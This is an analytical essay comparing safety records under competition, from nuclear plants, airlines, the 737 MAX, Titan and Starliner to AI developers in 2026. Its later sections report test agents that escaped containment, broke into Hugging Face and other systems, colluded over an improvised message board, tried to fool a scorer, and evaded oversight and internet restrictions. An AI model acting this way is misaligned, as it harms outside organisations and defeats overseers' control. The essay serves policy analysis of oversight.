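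American reactors became much more reliable after the Three Mile Island accident. In 1980 the median reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's running. By 1990 it had fewer than two, and the median has since fallen to about zero. Reactors also went from producing about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s.

INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because every plant joined, leaving none for comparison. The NRC was tightening its rules on training and equipment in the same years, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits those reforms with helping to make nuclear power relatively safe. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, disputed this in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), using the NRC's own data to argue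 that the agency had left some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years and leaned towards the industry.

The group's suspicion looked better founded in 2002, again at Davis-Besse. Workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's staff had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the plant run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that the delay was due in large part to a wish to save the owner money. INPO's inspectors had missed the damage too. The owner, the regulator and the peer inspectors all failed, partly because each trusted the others' checks and the plant's good record.

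INPO also keeps its grades and reports confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from the public, reasoning that companies might otherwise stop handing them over. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid, but it means outsiders have to take much of the system on trust.

Many utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost no customers by helping another plant. The arrangement continued after reactors were later sold into competitive markets. Airlines are a harder test of such cooperation, because they have competed for the same passengers from the start.

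### How competing airlines learn from one another

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

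The American airline system now has several ways to stop that from happening again. The NTSB investigates accidents. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, so it does not answer to the FAA, whose rules or controllers may be part of the cause. The manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union send experts to help collect the facts, because they know the aircraft best, but only the Board's staff write the analysis. The Board's members then vote on the probable cause, usually in public.

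The NTSB publishes its evidence along with its conclusions, so competitors and foreign regulators can check them. Lawyers suing for damages cannot use the conclusions in court, which gives companies a little less reason to be defensive. The NTSB cannot fine anyone or change a rule. Like the board that oversees America's nuclear weapons plants, it makes recommendations, which the regulator must answer but may reject. But airlines also have a regulator that can ground their aircraft the same day.

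Near misses need a different approach, because often only the crew knows one has happened. In 1975, after the TWA crash, the FAA invited pilots to report their own errors, but many distrusted an agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over the collection the following year and still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in reports, and NASA's analysts check them for urgent hazards, then remove names and other identifying details. The FAA normally waives the penalty for anyone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

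Nobody can calculate error rates from voluntary reports, because some crews report far more than others. Airlines therefore also use software to check recordings from ordinary flights for events such as approaches that are too steep or too fast. Since 2007 an FAA programme run by MITRE, a non-profit, has pooled such data from airlines that carry nearly all American traffic. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but cannot see a named rival's figures. If crews from five airlines all get warnings about high ground near the same airport, the route is a more likely cause than any one airline's training.

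In 1997, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members sorted past fatal accidents by type, such as flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimated how much each remedy would have reduced the risk. They agreed on a list of remedies, mostly without waiting for new rules, and tracked whether each airline had adopted them. The team reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

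That figure probably overstates the team's own effect. Safety had been improving for decades, and the mid-1990s were unusually bad years, so some recovery was likely anyway. But the improvement lasted. Excluding small commuter services, no accident on an American scheduled passenger airline killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025.

The airlines share this information because they would gain little by keeping it secret. Passengers frightened by one airline's crash may avoid flying altogether, and a report about a confusing chart tells a rival nothing about fares or routes. Airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than their competitors, and the rules of the data programmes discourage using the data for such advertising or for punishment. Rivals can evidently cooperate on safety while competing hard on everything else, although the government paid for much of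 the data-sharing system and wrote its protections.

Sharing data does not guarantee that anyone will look at it. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB found in existing records that, on 85 occasions in little more than three years, a helicopter and an airliner near that airport had passed within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data but had not acted on the pattern.

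### The Boeing 737 MAX

The airline system also depends on manufacturers to tell the regulator and pilots what an aircraft can do, and Boeing failed to do that with the 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. By one estimate the model had made about 650,000 flights, so a passenger's risk of death on each flight was around 1 in 325,000, about 40 times the worldwide average that Barnett and Reig Torra calculated for those years.

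The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of how the aircraft entered service. It begins with Boeing's rival, Airbus, which launched the A320neo in December 2010 with engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737 and that a new aircraft would probably be better. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, reportedly told Boeing's chief executive that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses.

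Boeing changed its mind within months. One analyst estimated that developing a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and putting new engines on the old one about $3 billion. In July American Airlines ordered 260 Airbuses but also pledged to buy 100 of the new 737s.

The new engines were too big to fit in the old position under the wing, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which could lead to a stall. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the airflow. On both fatal flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

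Boeing had a commercial reason to draw as little attention to MCAS as possible. Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to move to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". That year managers also rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed display, partly because it might have led to simulator training.

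Boeing's own tests had already shown the danger. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Hours later the company asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

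The FAA did not know partly because it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. For more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, as other countries' regulators do, because it could not afford enough specialists to check everything itself. At least four of these representatives at Boeing knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In 2015 one representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and others raised similar worries in 2016, but colleagues dismissed them. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who replied reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of complaining about it.

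More FAA staff would have helped only if the agency's managers had listened to them. The committee found cases involving Boeing aircraft where FAA managers overruled their own engineers after the company objected.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It sent pilots a warning and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second MAX crashed four months after the first. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the United States did, so at that point foreign regulators were a better check on Boeing than the FAA was.

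Democratic staff wrote the House report and plainly wanted to change the law. They say much less about the airlines' mistakes than about Boeing's. The day before the Lion Air crash, for example, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and survived because a third pilot in the cockpit worked out that they should cut electric power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this step, so the next crew did not know about it. Still, most of the evidence against Boeing comes from its own emails and test records.

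The 737 MAX is the clearest case in these industries of competition making a product more dangerous. The pressure came from a rival, and the documents show that it shaped particular engineering choices. The case does not show that competition always has this effect, since Airbus faced the same pressure and its A320neo had no comparable disaster. Boeing's 787, a new design, had also passed certification with flawed batteries and weak FAA oversight, and regulators grounded it in 2013. The market for large airliners was also nearly a duopoly, and in Polborn's model two is the most dangerous number of competitors when the prize is modest.

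The crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, more than the roughly $7 billion it had saved by not designing a new aircraft. Boeing would not have made that choice had it foreseen the crashes, so its managers probably misjudged the risk, as NASA's had with the Shuttle. Managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and NASA had sent its managers a similar screensaver before the Columbia disaster. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a factory supervisor and retired naval officer, told the head of the 737 programme that the military would stop production if it had safety problems like those he was seeing. According to Pierson, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

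The losses did not quickly fix Boeing's safety problems either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts, though nobody died.

### A submersible that avoided inspection

Boeing had to persuade a regulator, but OceanGate, a small American company, avoided almost all outside inspection of Titan, the submersible it designed and used to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded during a dive, killing all five people aboard, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting it.

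The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced that a two-year investigation had found the deaths preventable and made 17 recommendations for stronger oversight. According to PortNews, the investigators' main findings were that nobody had certified Titan's carbon-fibre hull, that OceanGate had not investigated signs of structural trouble on earlier dives, and that the company had suppressed staff concerns about safety. Outdoor storage between seasons had probably weakened the hull as well.

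Submersible builders usually ask a classification society, an independent body that also certifies ships, to check the design, watch the tests and approve the finished vessel. OceanGate argued publicly that this process was too slow for new ideas. The law did not stop the company from diving without this approval, because Titan operated in international waters and flew no country's flag. Stricter rules would have applied to passengers, but OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists".

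Many experts had objected. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, wrote a report on the hull's dangers, and the company fired him. That March more than 30 specialists, some from rival companies, signed a letter warning that OceanGate's approach could end in catastrophe. Deliso (2025), in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, writes that Rush was warned repeatedly, and WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company's CEO* reports that he ignored the warnings and skirted regulations.

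Competitors therefore identified the fault five years before it killed anyone, but they could not stop the dives. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency, which handled the case slowly, and he eventually gave up after OceanGate sued him. The Coast Guard's investigators called this a missed opportunity for the government to intervene.

Will Kohnen, who organised the 2018 letter, said after the accident that only about ten submersibles in the world could dive as deep as Titan and that all the others were certified. Their owners also competed for customers and had much less money than Boeing, but they had given someone outside the company the power to reject the design. Titan is a single accident at an eccentric company, but it resembles China's uninspected village coal mines more than the airlines.

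### Two American spacecraft

NASA tried something between a monopoly and an open market when it replaced the Space Shuttle. In 2014 it hired two companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, paying up to $4.2 billion to Boeing for Starliner and up to $2.6 billion to SpaceX for a crewed version of its Dragon capsule. The companies owned and operated the vehicles, and NASA certified them. Dragon first carried astronauts in May 2020.

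Starliner took longer. NASA reported that two software errors and a loss of communications marred its first uncrewed test in 2019, and that reviewers found organisational problems in Boeing's work. Stuck valves stopped the next launch in 2021. The capsule reached the station in 2022, but some of its thrusters failed on the way.

On 5 June 2024, Starliner launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, for a mission of eight to 14 days. More thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and for a time it lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. The crew recovered control and docked. NASA and Boeing engineers then spent the summer testing thrusters in orbit and on the ground, without finding a cause that satisfied everyone. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring the crew home safely.

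In August 2024 NASA decided not to bring Wilmore and Williams home on Starliner. The capsule landed empty in New Mexico in September without a serious failure, and SpaceX launched its next Dragon with two astronauts instead of four to leave seats for them. They landed in March 2025. They would probably have survived a return on Starliner, but NASA could not have known that when it decided, and an empty landing is weak evidence about a fault that nobody had explained.

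The second supplier made it easier for NASA to be cautious. Unlike the managers who launched Challenger, those in 2024 could refuse the risk by extending two astronauts' stay and giving up two seats on a Dragon. The space station mattered just as much, because it gave the crew a safe place to wait. A second supplier is far less useful when a failure leaves no time to change vehicles.

A monopolist can also keep a spare, but a spare of the same design may have the same fault. When a Soyuz docked at the International Space Station lost its coolant in December 2022, Russia sent up an empty Soyuz to replace it two months later. The launch slipped while engineers checked whether a similar leak on a Russian cargo ship that February pointed to a common cause. Starliner and Dragon share far less of their design than two Soyuz do. If two vehicles are each unavailable 10% of the time for independent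 reasons, both will be unavailable only 1% of the time. If half of each vehicle's downtime comes from a fault they share, the figure rises to just over 5%.

Even unrelated failures can coincide. In July 2024, while Starliner was stuck at the space station, a SpaceX Falcon 9, the rocket that also launches Dragon, failed on a satellite launch, and the FAA grounded the rocket for about two weeks.

In February 2026 NASA published a 311-page report on its investigation of the Starliner flight (WLRN, 2026). The agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, also released his letter to staff (NASASpaceflight, 2026), and a standing panel of outside safety advisers was due to brief Congress. NASA classed the flight as a "Type A" mishap, its most serious category, which also includes Challenger and Columbia (Bloomberg Government, *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters*, 2026). The category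 is broad, though. Nobody was hurt on Starliner, and NASA based the classification on the loss of manoeuvrability and the financial damage.

NASA found that its wish to have two suppliers had made the Starliner flight more dangerous. It said managers had let that aim influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. NASA had spent ten years and billions of dollars trying to create an alternative to SpaceX, and rejecting Starliner would have left SpaceX with a monopoly. Managers can therefore take risks to preserve competition as well as to beat competitors.

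The investigators also found that NASA knew too little about the capsule to certify it confidently, because it had bought a service and taken what the report called a "limited touch" approach to Boeing, according to Aerospace America. Isaacman said that earlier investigations by NASA and Boeing had often stopped before finding the real cause of a fault, and had either applied a fix or accepted the fault as unexplained. Vaughan found a similar pattern at NASA in the 1980s, when the agency had only one spacecraft.

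Isaacman is not a neutral judge of the two companies, because he had paid SpaceX for two private flights on Dragon and commanded both. But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, before he took office, and NASA accepted it as final. Boeing did not publicly dispute the findings and said it remained committed to the programme. The cause of the thruster failures was still unknown, and Isaacman said no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and fixed it.

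The United States was meanwhile back to relying on one vehicle, SpaceX's Dragon, to carry its astronauts. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company would begin decommissioning Dragon immediately. He withdrew the threat within hours.

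## The AI developers' own safety record under competition

American AI developers compete as directly as Boeing and Airbus, but no regulator has to approve their systems before release, and no agency like the NTSB is responsible for investigating their accidents. Their record in 2025 and 2026 is therefore the most direct evidence of how competing developers behave under light regulation. But it covers only one industry over two years, nearly all the known incidents happened in 2026, and there is no centralised AI project to compare it with.

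### Agents that reached outside systems

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal and tools and works through many steps with little supervision. Developers test how well their agents can hack, partly to find out how dangerous they are. These tests should take place in closed environments, but in 2026 several companies admitted that agents in testing or training had reached real outside systems. The table lists the main cases.

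| Developer and system | When it happened | When it became public | Who made it public first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face's servers | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July | Hugging Face, without knowing whose agents they were |
| OpenAI: accounts on four other online services | July 2026 | 28 July | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta: real-world systems | By August 2026 | Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack | Meta |
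| OpenAI: US government websites, which agents probed | Summer 2026 | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: an outside chatbot | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| Australian government's Medicare portal | 2026 | By November | One of the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack |
| Google | 2026 | By December | The press, after which Google confirmed it |

Anthropic's cases happened during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed them at least three months after the earliest one occurred and two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of such admissions after the Hugging Face attack, including the Australian one. One company's disclosure evidently led others to check their own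 records, or at least to publish what they already knew.

The table gives a minimum count of incidents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tests they ran, so we can't calculate an accident rate. Developers that look harder will also find more incidents. xAI does not appear in the table, which could mean that nothing happened there or that nobody looked.

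### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company's servers over a weekend. The company had told the police but did not know which AI model the attacker had used.

OpenAI did not know either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the timeline from OpenAI's technical report. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer and asked whether the attack had exposed any of its data. Two days later a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside OpenAI. On 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly the next day. According to a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference,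 described in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. That may be accurate for OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had already detected the attack, stopped it and announced it publicly.

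The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. OpenAI's slowness to notice also allowed its agents to break into part of its own cloud systems on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face. They were able to read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials belonging to the security monitoring tool.

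OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs. About six weeks before the attack, a team noticed agents going online without permission and exchanging messages on an improvised board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board, and they decided the test could continue. NASA's managers had made similar decisions about foam on the Shuttle. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by forbidden means, so the agents may have learned some of this behaviour in training.

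Hugging Face looked for an intruder because it was the victim, and it would have had the same reason to do so if the agents had belonged to a government. Exposing the problem therefore did not require a rival. But Hugging Face could not identify the agents, and a secret state project could have kept quiet about its part in the attack, which might have left the public with an unsolved break-in. This made OpenAI's admission as important as Hugging Face's detection, though Hugging Face was already analysing more than 17,000 recorded actions and might have traced the agents eventually.

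Having several suppliers of AI unexpectedly helped the victim, Hugging Face, analyse the attack. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

### What the outside investigators could and couldn't do

OpenAI invited two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. The investigators published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

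Wijk and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a hacking test. They found that the agents had learned to produce the answers themselves within hours. Many agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so they could make cheating look legitimate. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

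The difference matters for misalignment risk because a company that accepted the original explanation might only guard its answers better, whereas the revised one describes agents that worked together to deceive the system that judged them. INSAG corrected the official Soviet account of Chernobyl after six years, while OpenAI's account lasted five weeks. The comparison is rough, since computer records are easier to recover than the state of an exploded reactor, but a secret programme would not normally have let outsiders read roughly 1,300 transcripts of its agents' reasoning.

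OpenAI still controlled much of the investigation. It chose the questions and the period covered, and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to its own systems, and its response. It could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they considered unreliable. They took no fee, but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

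They also admitted to a worry that the NTSB, with its legal right to enter, does not have. METR depends on good relations with developers, and the team knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next accident. Wijk and colleagues write that this worry influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

State governments also scrutinised OpenAI on their own initiative. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. In November California sued. According to ITPro, California's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of putting growth before safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court, and the number depends on what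 California counts as an incident.

In September the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates AI models, also published unwelcome results from tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Separate companies with the same contractor

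The developers' failures were less independent than their rivalry might suggest, because separate companies had used the same security firm, Irregular, to evaluate their models. A mistake in a shared contractor's test environment could expose several companies' models at once. This is a small case of the correlated failure that weakens the draws argument. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later described incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

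The contractor cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI ran the Hugging Face test itself. Another possible cause is that most developers train their agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and receives a reward when it succeeds. A model trained this way may learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which would help explain why METR found incidents at every major company.

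Merging the companies would not remove either source of failure. A national project would probably hire the same few testing firms, and it would inherit the same training methods. It might fix a known fault faster, since one instruction would reach every team, but there would be no other developer whose admission of a fault could prompt it to check its own records.

### Evidence that rivals affected safety decisions

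The clearest evidence of racing comes from Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards it intends to have before it builds more dangerous systems, and earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

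This condition puts something close to the racing models' relationship between lead and caution into a company's own rules. However, it is evidence only of what the company plans to do. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge when a pause became expensive, and a company that expected to break it may have been right to say so. A state project with a foreign rival could also adopt the same condition.

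In early September, about a week after publishing its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that the company presented the model as ahead of Anthropic's while acknowledging that Astra still sometimes tried to evade human oversight. However, OpenAI had delayed Astra and first gave it to a limited number of organisations, so the launch is weaker evidence of racing than Anthropic's change of policy.

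In November METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data, which found that the company was improving its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR attributed most of the increase to AI systems doing research themselves. During METR's study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

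A developer with no rivals would also use AI to speed up its work, so faster research is not necessarily a sign of racing. The worry is whether precautions kept pace. From her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already passed a threshold the policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had not announced this, but it promised its own analysis.

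Readers could not check the most important part of METR's argument, because Anthropic had removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Competition therefore led to its own kind of secrecy. The second reason may well be sound, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR and Anthropic for the evidence.

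### Developers that stopped work

OpenAI slowed down alone several times in 2026, contrary to what simple racing models predict. On 20 July it shut down the service that its training runs depended on. It then kept one kind of training paused for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

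The pauses slowed OpenAI less than it might seem. After tests in August suggested that Astra might have advanced hacking abilities, the company cut the computing power for Astra-class models by about 59% in a week. It also raised the allocation to its other models by about 17%, which offset most of the cut. If Astra-class models had been using 25 of every 100 chips and other models 75, Astra-class models would have lost about 15 chips and the others would have gained about 13, leaving OpenAI's total use only 2% lower.

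Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In February the company had dropped its pledge to pause, but that summer it did pause some of its work. However, a narrow pause is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development, and Anthropic made it after its own agents had attacked real organisations.

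On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got online despite restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other work in which its most capable models could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later the company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal safety tests in which the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

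Giving up a planned product is the strongest evidence here that competitors can restrain themselves. But OpenAI acted after a public scandal, with prosecutors and the press watching, so the pauses may have resulted more from outside scrutiny than from competition or its absence. The pauses also can't show how rivals respond when one company slows down for safety, which Gan's model tries to predict, because Anthropic was dealing with its own incidents.

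### Promises to let evaluators in

Before the summer, outside evaluators worked under tight restrictions. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's text. On 12 September Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

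On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

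Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. The team's six members received company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or some details of how the models are built. Anthropic can require redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand but cannot veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

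Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is somewhat generous to Anthropic, since bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

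A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the evaluators as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave or work internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

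The table compares four arrangements in which outsiders examined a developer in 2026.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR tests GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model and its reasoning, through a remote connection; answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI approves the text |
| METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face attack, August | Six days on site; about 1,300 transcripts; conversations with staff | OpenAI can redact non-public information; investigators can describe their terms |
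| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people with laptops, offices and internal tools | No approval needed; redactions only in narrow categories, which METR can criticise |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months; selected models and data; staff approved by OpenAI | OpenAI redacts confidential information; Apollo can explain the limits on its work |

Access improved between June and November, but OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, it must tell OpenAI before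 having a substantive conversation. That rule would discourage the kind of person who warned about Titan's hull. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety, who said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The timing gives remaining staff a reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders, though it does not show why OpenAI fired the three.

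Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed, which supports part of the magazine's criticism. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), is more generous. He welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily, but agrees that it has not done what Altman promised.

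Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. A weak common standard can give a company a respectable reason to do less than it had promised on its own. INPO's inspections of nuclear plants were voluntary too, but a regulator and an insurer gave them force. The accord has no such backing, and nothing in it would stop Anthropic or OpenAI from dismissing the evaluators.

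## How far the historical record carries over to AI

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies invited them. If the United States merged its frontier developers into one project, the government would decide whether to invite any. The project would probably have state money, private contractors, tight secrecy and orders to beat China. The American nuclear weapons complex was set up in much the same way to compete with the Soviet Union, and so was the Navy's reactor programme, which had a far better safety record. But the Navy's methods were hard to copy, even within the government. Unless its founders planned carefully, an AI project would more likely end up like the weapons plants, where contractors judged their own safety in secret.

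### Designs that try to avoid this

Forethought's draft treaty would give other governments a say. The United States would hold just over half of the votes, but deploying a model or releasing its weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model) would take a two-thirds majority. Half of the project's computing power would sit outside the United States. The leaders of every founding member could shut down the data centres with kill switches, and each member would hold only part of the encrypted weights.

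Partners with these powers could act as outside inspectors, much as China, the European Union and Canada did when they grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. But they would have to use the powers against their largest member, and the treaty's author suspects the United States would not accept the kill switches.

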